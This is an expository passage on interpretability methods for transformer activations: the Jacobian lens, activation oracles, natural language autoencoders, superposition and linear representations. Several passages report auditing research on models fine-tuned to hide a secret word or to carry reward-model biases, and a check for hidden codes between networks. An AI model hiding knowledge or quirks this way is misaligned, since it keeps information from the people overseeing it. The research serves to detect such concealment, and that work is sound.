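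Reading a vector through the output layer also misses much of what the vector does. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* builds a region from the unembedding vector of the predicted token and the directions along which prompts differ most. On prompts with one-token answers, this region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model tested, partly because the method caps the number of directions it extracts. Disturbing the highest-variance directions changed the text immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. The many remaining directions hardly affect the current token's scores, but they were also necessary for generating text.

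### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that also shows what the model might say later. They started from the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of the final stream for a small change in each coordinate at an earlier layer. For a source position *t*, they computed it for the same position and every later one, *t′*, and averaged over positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

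$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the "spider" example, the Jacobian includes the factor of 1.5 that the logit lens leaves out. Multiplying it by the early vector (0, 2) gives (3, 2), so "spider" gets the correct score of 3. One can also combine the Jacobian with the unembedding vector *u* first, which gives the token a vector of its own at that layer:

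$$v=J_\ell^{\top}u$$

In this example the vector is (1, 1.5), and its dot product with (0, 2) is again 3. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average. It also finds that language and vision models agree in this space approximately up to a rotation, so they seem to share the relations between the vectors but not the axes.

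Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these steps more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Averaging over ten texts was enough for the J-lens to outperform both other lenses.

### What the J-space experiments found

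A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its stream has coordinates, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can usually produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, typically at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space consists of many narrow cones, one for each choice of tokens, and is not a subspace despite its name.

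In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance. To test whether the model uses this small part, Gurnee and colleagues swapped an activation vector's components along two J-lens vectors and left the rest unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

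The "spider" vector could have partly encoded the answer, "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

They also found that the model can use one vector to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, as numbers did.

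To compare the J-space with the rest of a vector, they built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts about each concept, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. In the first experiment below, the model had to name an item it had thought of, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In the second, the model had to answer a question with an unspoken intermediate step, and a swap succeeded if the new answer ranked first.

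| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. This small part has most of the effect, but the method favours that result. J-lens vectors are by definition directions with a large average effect on the output, and all changes in the naming experiment were the same size, so changes in other directions should typically have less effect.

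The results are more informative when swapping a concept affects some tasks and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. However, they left the passage itself unaltered, so the model could still have picked up the language from there.

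An experiment on line lengths avoids that problem because the swaps covered every position. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places even though no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model apparently tracks line length in some other form and adds a verbal form when a task requires it.

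Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, apart from those of likely next tokens, had similarly uneven effects. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Summaries and translations got much worse. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a "global workspace", the name that one theory of consciousness gives to information that many parts of the brain can use. They don't claim the model has experiences.

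*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens's averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, last over many tokens and stay the same across contexts. The lens could therefore miss a concept that matters only briefly or in unusual contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs, many of which pair a token with itself, contributes most of the Jacobian's total size, and it proposes leaving out the rest as noise.

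The J-lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and measures how well that direction matches the activation. To check that the ranking of candidates comes from the activation, it keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in a different activation and tests whether the ranking changes accordingly.

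### Readers that answer in words

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to describe one of its vectors. It runs the model on a second prompt, for example a list of names with short descriptions, and replaces the vector at the last name with the one under study. The model then continues with a description. When the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" came from the first layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. When it came from the sixth layer, the model described Diana, so by then the vector represented the whole name.

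Models aren't trained to read a vector from a later layer in this way, so their answers are often poor. Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. To make the training data, they gave a model instructions such as "talk like a pirate", collected its activations and wrote questions whose answers followed from the instructions.

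Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million varied examples. Some ask for the tokens before or after the one that produced the activation, which lets developers generate training data from any text. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation *v*. After the second layer, the method adds *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

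$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that had learned a secret word and gave hints about it without using it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by training a "verbalizer" to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text and a "reconstructor" to turn the text back into an activation. Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstruction's score is the fraction of variance explained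 (FVE), the measure McCann used to compare copies of Pythia. Initial training on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

In an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped explain why the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

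### Whether a description comes from the vector

A description can be plausible without revealing anything about the model. The describer is a language model, so it may recover some of the input text from the vector and guess the rest. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by reconstructing the input text from activations and answering the test questions from that text alone. This worked about as well as the describers on some standard tests. Those tests may measure how much of the text the vector preserves. If so, they would be poor tests of whether a method can find information the model has but doesn't output.

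Models with secret words are a better test, because the word is nowhere in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer, trained only on the base model, to three fine-tuned versions of that model, each with its own secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers at positions where the text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested.

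Such secrets are an unusually clear case, though, because the describer often contains the same information as the model it describes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this about its own verbalizer, which starts from the same base model, but does not distinguish information in the vector from information already in the verbalizer.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive results has this problem. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, although its own training text never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it may already have contained this information. Auditing agents that used the descriptions still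 found the cause of the model's odd behaviour, so the tool is useful wherever the information came from.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions help with facts that a model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text itself. This suggests that the activations contain information the model can't easily report, at least in a model of this size. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so these questions would be a poor test for it.

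Descriptions were less informative about why the model did something. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. Scores for detecting this from a description stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method didn't help. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

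Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description. With longer training, the reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and the methods behind mental arithmetic. The title of a critical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), sums up the concern that a text can let the reconstructor pick out the right vector without explaining what the vector does.

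The score could also be high because the two networks have developed a hidden code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many individual claims are still false. For example, one description named a source that the input text, which was about Korean historical records, didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These checks only cover claims about the input text, because there is no record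 of the model's thoughts to compare other claims with.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists similar faults in activation oracles, including invented details and vagueness, and suggests better training conversations and input from several layers.

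Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the new rhyme was usually "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so this is better evidence than the rhyme test that the description had captured something the model was using.

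### What a mixture leaves out

All these methods read the vector as a mixture. A J-lens reading might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how the model relates them or which later blocks use each one. A written description can state a relation, but it doesn't show which part of the vector the statement is about. It can also leave a part out. When *Verbalizing Activation Differences* combined vectors as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

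A description can get a high reconstruction score and still omit something important. At an FVE of 0.7, 30% of the variance is missing. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the part of a concept vector that had most of the effect on the model's reports made up only 6–7% of its variance, so a description with that score could in principle miss that part entirely.

A vector's relations to other points can't determine how it divides into parts either. The point (4, 3) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2), and also of (4, 0) and (0, 3). Its neighbours and all its unembedding scores are the same in both cases.

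## Why directions can carry meaning

One way to divide a vector into parts is by the weights that read it. Blocks read the stream through weighted sums, so the activation of each neuron in an MLP block depends only on the stream's value along one direction. The same is true of each number in a head's queries, keys and values, and of each logit.

A single neuron can detect a property of the input only if that property affects the stream's value along some direction, which need not be an axis.

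However, the model may also use properties that don't have their own directions. Suppose three texts have the values −3, 0 and 3 along some direction, and the property is being far from zero. One neuron can compute ReLU(*x*) and another ReLU(−*x*), and their sum is 3 for the first text, 0 for the second and 3 for the third. The block has used the property, even though no threshold along the original direction separates the first and third texts from the second. A neuron may also read a direction that mixes several features.

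### Whether linear readers force linear features

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the architecture forces any feature that passes through a linear interface, such as the unembedding, into a fixed subspace that is the same in every context. Their proof starts from a feature *f* that some fixed weighted sum of the logits can recover. A weighted sum of logits is also a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, so there is a vector *w* with

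$$w\cdot h(c)=g(f(c))$$

for every context *c*, where *h*(*c*) is the stream and *g* assigns a number to each value of the feature. Two contexts with the same value of *f* must then have the same value along *w*, and they can differ only in directions perpendicular to it.

The proof is valid but assumes most of what it is meant to explain. The unembedding vectors normally span the whole space, so a weighted sum of logits can reproduce any linear probe. The theorem's assumption therefore amounts to one linear probe recovering a feature in every context, which is nearly the same as its conclusion that the feature is linearly readable in every context. The theorem doesn't explain why a model's features should meet that assumption.

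A more informative experiment is by Saurez and colleagues, who trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the vectors fed to the MLP reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and there the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear component can therefore use features that a linear probe mostly misses. But every MLP block in an ordinary transformer is nonlinear, so the experiment is also a reason to expect some such features in the middle layers.

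They also predict that a word's own vector gives the direction of its concept, so the vector for "France" should pick out "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, using word vectors this way identified the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. These figures are for the best of the model's many attention heads, so selecting that head may account for some of the accuracy. The results show that some concepts have similar directions in different contexts, but not that the architecture requires this.

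Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute linear features to training instead. Their argument starts from the last layer, where the softmax makes the log-odds of two tokens linear in the final normalised stream *h*:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$$

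If the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open, then *h* has the same dot product with both differences of unembedding vectors in those contexts. The two difference vectors can therefore differ only along directions orthogonal to *h* in all of these contexts, and apart from those directions they are parallel.

Real text rarely has such matching odds, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent. When a context settles the gender, training keeps pushing the log-odds further towards the right word. This resembles training a two-way classifier, for which gradient descent is known to approach the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Every word pair that differs only in gender approaches the same direction. The proof simplifies the loss and holds the context vectors fixed, so it covers only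 part of real training.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure isn't specific to an architecture. They assume nothing about the layers before the output, so the conclusion holds there, but they do assume that a softmax of dot products produces the probabilities. Both explanations therefore depend on the linear output layer, and we can't infer much from either about features that only the middle layers use.

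### Storing more features than coordinates

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in this space have a dot product of typical size 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 features a random direction. At one token, feature *i* is active with strength 1, and so are 100 others. Reading the stream along *i*'s own direction gives

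$$v_i\cdot h = 1+\sum_{j\neq i} v_i\cdot v_j$$

where the sum runs over the other active features. Its 100 terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total is typically √100/64, or about 0.16. The signal is more than six times as large as the noise. The 99,899 inactive features add nothing, so the noise depends on how many features are active at once and not on how many the model stores. With 1,000 others active it would be about 0.49, and readings would be unreliable.

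A neuron can remove much of this noise by subtracting a threshold before it applies its nonlinear function. With a threshold of 0.7, on average fewer than one of the 99,899 absent features would get through, while about three of the active ones would be missed. (This assumes that the directions are unrelated. Features that are often active together and have overlapping directions would interfere more.)

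Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models*, found that small networks learn to use superposition. The network compresses a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$\hat{x}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *WᵀW* contains the dot products between these directions. If features are active most of the time, the network gives the most important ones perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them than it has dimensions, which causes some interference.

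The stored directions often form regular shapes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that for some sizes these are regular polygons. Suppose five features, A to E, point to the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane. When only A is active, with a value of 1, taking the dot product with each feature's direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the rest, so the network identifies the active feature correctly. Scaling up the weights can restore A's value to 1.

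This fails if A and C are active together. They nearly cancel, so each has a readout of 0.19. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, for a readout of 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network's output shows B as active, although B is the only one of the three features that is absent. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if two features are rarely active at once.

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to compute absolute values of features in superposition. They suggest that a real network may noisily simulate a much larger one in which few neurons are active at a time.

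The transition to superposition can be gradual. Even when every feature is equally important, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that avoid superposition, networks that use it but leave out some features, and networks that represent every feature.

In these experiments, researchers choose the features and know how often each is active. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that one can't measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that requires knowing the model's true features. The toy results show that gradient descent can find superposition and that superposition helps when features are rare, but not how much of it a language model uses.

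### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A model stores features linearly if its vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. It makes them linearly accessible if a dot product can recover each strength. Suppose there are *m* features in all, of which at most *k* are active at once. The number of dimensions needed, up to constant factors, depends on the method of reading:

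| Method of reading | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, including slow nonlinear ones | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | – |
| One dot product per feature | *k*² log *m* | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) |

The number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the stream, whether they are read with dot products or with the best nonlinear methods. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width required with dot products, and only roughly doubles it with the best nonlinear methods.

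*k* is squared because the bounds must hold for every combination of *k* active features, including those whose overlaps all have the same sign. If each overlap is at most μ, the total error can reach *k*μ. Keeping the error within ε requires μ to be at most ε/*k*, and finding *m* random directions with overlaps that small takes about (log *m*)/μ² dimensions. Substituting ε/*k* for μ gives about *k*² log *m*/ε² dimensions.

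This guarantee is much stricter than the estimate of typical noise above. With 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 features and an allowed error of 0.5, the constants in the proof guarantee correct readings for only four active features. The same space handled 100 in the earlier example because overlaps normally cancel. A language model can probably tolerate rare errors, so the typical case seems the better guide to what it can store. Garg and colleagues also show that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each reading doesn't greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed in the worst case.

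*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions can fit in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates. It limits the overlap between any two directions to a cosine of 0.0645, which is the mean cosine between pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations. Only about 277 random directions could all stay within this limit, but optimising the directions raises the estimate to about 40 million.

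The contrast is less meaningful than it looks, partly because the figure of 277 requires every pair to stay below 0.0645, while the embeddings only have to do so for most pairs. By that looser standard, random vectors in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.031 however many there are, which is better than the trained embeddings. The figure of 40 million is also extrapolated from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors. Guha warns that the estimates are extremely sensitive to the tolerance. In a model with 8,192 coordinates, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimated capacity from 240 million to 200 trillion. The geometry clearly leaves room for many more features than coordinates, but these estimates don't show how many features a model has learned.

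### The strong and weak hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features as directions. As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this could mean either that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form).

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and there are several. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and a type of recurrent network represents a token's position by the size of a vector. The weak form has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. But it is very hard to refute because it only covers some features, so finding one without a direction doesn't contradict it.

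Early work on Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to produce legal moves in the game, then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's vectors. Nonlinear probes were accurate but linear ones were poor, which looked like evidence against a linear representation of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned this conclusion by changing the labels. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% by the fourth layer. Adding and subtracting vectors along these directions also changed the model's moves as expected. In a similar study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023),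 probes with the new labels scored 90.8% at the earliest layer and 99.5% at the last.

The new labels suit the game because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on the discs' colours. They also explain why the old probes failed. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 also stands for black's turn and −1 for white's, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. The black cases are therefore (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No straight line separates the black cases from the white ones, so a model can represent both whose disc it is and whose turn it is linearly even though a linear probe for colour fails.

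Given this result, one failed probe doesn't justify a broad conclusion, but the weak hypothesis also becomes harder to test, because a researcher can always try another set of labels. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify the model, the place in the network, the feature, the data and an acceptable error for each claim. A failure then refutes that claim, whatever happens with other features. As an example, they cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found linear relations between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in training text, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often.

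Even a precise claim about linear representation depends on which differences between models one ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in this respect. For example, if a linear probe can separate two groups of points, some linear probe can still separate them after any invertible linear map, including one that stretches the space. Perpendicular features remain perpendicular after a rotation, but generally not after stretching.

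The Othello probes show that the board state is linearly readable, and the interventions suggest that the model uses it. However, the direction that best measures a feature is not necessarily the one that best changes it.

### Measuring a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) relates the two directions mathematically. It defines a concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. The log-odds between the two tokens in a pair are the dot product of the residual stream with the difference between their unembedding vectors. If these differences point the same way for all such pairs, their common direction therefore measures the concept.

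When added to the stream, the direction that changes a concept must also make that concept more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, so making the next word female shouldn't also make it French.

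Suppose these four tokens are the whole vocabulary and have two-dimensional unembedding vectors:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (0, 0) | roi (0.6, 0.8) |
| Female | queen (1, 0) | reine (1.6, 0.8) |

The measuring vector for gender is (1, 0) in both languages, and the one for language is (0.6, 0.8) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises the log-odds of a female word by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of a French word by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead still raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 but leaves the log-odds of a French word unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The vector that measures gender therefore points in a different direction from the vector that changes gender without changing language.

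The ordinary dot product doesn't reveal this relation. After the final normalisation, angles are as arbitrary as the cosines in the simple linear models discussed earlier. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, applying any invertible map to the final stream and the matching inverse to the unembedding vectors leaves the output probabilities the same. One therefore has to choose how to measure the angles.

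Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. Their concrete version uses the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary:

$$\langle u,u'\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}^{-1}\,u'$$

Multiplying a measuring vector by Cov⁻¹ then gives the changing vector. In the example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\begin{pmatrix}0.34&0.12\\0.12&0.16\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

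which points the same way as (1, −0.75). The two measuring vectors are also perpendicular under the new inner product, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. It works exactly here because all four combinations of gender and language are equally common. In a real vocabulary, this kind of independence is an assumption.

Garg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from superposition. To avoid interference, a feature's writing vector must be nearly perpendicular to other features' reading vectors, but not necessarily to their writing vectors. They construct cases where all the writing vectors are nearly parallel and each feature's writing and reading vectors are nearly perpendicular. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to one and the permitted error is small, each feature's writing and reading vectors must point in almost the same direction.

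Defining concepts by pairs of single tokens is restrictive. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no token makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so truthfulness has no suitable pairs. A pair can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Using many pairs helps because most won't share these accidental differences.

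### What the geometry can show

In Llama 2, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, English-to-French translation and several other concepts. The directions for causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Using the inverse covariance in that inner product is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues, citing Golechha and others, report that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. After whitening in 4,096 dimensions, unrelated vectors should have cosines of around 1/64 whether or not the concepts are causally separable.

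A later paper by Park and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, has a similar problem. It extends the theory to features without an opposite, such as being an animal, and tests it on more than 900 concepts arranged in a hierarchy. According to the theory, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and in the models tested it roughly was. As a control, the paper replaced the "animal" vector with a random vector *r*. But *r* is nearly perpendicular to the "mammal" vector *v*, so (*v* − *r*)·*r* is about −‖*r*‖², which can't be close to zero, as perpendicularity requires. The control would therefore fail whether or not the model represented the hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the predicted shapes appear practically everywhere,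 even where they shouldn't.

Tests of behaviour are more convincing. If adding the gender vector changes "king" to "queen" without affecting the odds of French against English, and a random vector of the same size doesn't work as well, the result is hard to explain by high-dimensional geometry alone.

The theory also covers only the last layer, where the log-odds are exactly linear in the stream. Researchers usually find the clearest linear features in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other properties in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They consider the reason an open problem, and they object to using results about the last layer to justify linear methods at other layers.

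Extending the theory to an earlier layer would require knowing what the remaining blocks do to a vector. The Jacobian lens approximates this with an average over contexts, so the difference between its vectors for "queen" and "king" is an approximate measuring direction for gender at that layer. In a particular context, though, the later blocks may respond differently from this average, so the exact relation between measuring and changing no longer holds.

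## Finding directions with labelled examples

To find directions at earlier layers, researchers usually collect texts that differ in one property, record the model's vectors for them, and compute a direction from the vectors and their labels. There are several ways to compute the direction, and they can give different results for the same data.

### From film reviews to a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared several methods for finding a sentiment direction. They wrote short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and negative versions with words like "horrible" and "hated". For each review they recorded the residual stream at the adjective, which gave them vectors labelled positive or negative.

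The simplest method is the difference of means. It averages the vectors in each group and subtracts:

$$\delta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

A linear probe instead looks for weights *w* that predict the labels. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the predicted probability that a review is positive is

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the correct labels are as probable as possible, and *w*, rescaled to length one, is the direction.

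In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both were spread over many coordinates, as expected if the stored axes have no special role.

To test whether a model uses such a direction *v*, Tigges and colleagues ran it on a "base" review and a "source" review of opposite sentiment. They then gave the base vector the source's value along *v* and left the rest alone:

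$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+\big((h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method. "Shift" is the average change in the model's preference for a positive over a negative continuation, where 100% corresponds to the whole gap between the two reviews. "Flipped" is the share of predictions that switched between positive and negative. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the directions were found using the invented ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction specifically for this swap.

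| Direction | Invented reviews, shift | Invented reviews, flipped | Real reviews, shift | Real reviews, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

For sentiment, then, it hardly matters whether one takes the averages or the probe. For other properties it can matter a lot.

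### When the average and the classifier disagree

Suppose true statements have the average vector (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the class means differ by (2, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. If the groups are normally distributed, the best linear classifier reads along

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}10.5\\-9.5\end{pmatrix}$$

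which is about 42 degrees from the mean difference.

Although the second coordinate has the same average in both groups, it helps tell them apart because it rises and falls with the first for reasons unrelated to truth. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of this shared variation, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the averages 2 apart. When half the statements are true, the mean difference classifies 84% of them correctly and *w* classifies 99%.

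For steering, however, adding (2, 0) moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one, so any linear reading by a later block changes by the average difference between the groups, whatever the block's weights are. The step along the classifier's direction that changes the classifier's score by the same amount is (1.1, −1.0), which moves the average false statement to (0.1, −1.0). A block that reads the first coordinate then gets only 55% of the intended change, and the second coordinate changes even though it is unrelated to truth.

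It therefore makes sense to read with the classifier and steer with the mean difference. The last layer had the same split between measuring and changing, but here the directions are estimated from examples. But the classifier's advantage depends on the covariance, which may differ in new kinds of text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), whose analysis the example follows, applies the covariance correction only when testing on statements from the same dataset and uses the plain mean difference everywhere else.

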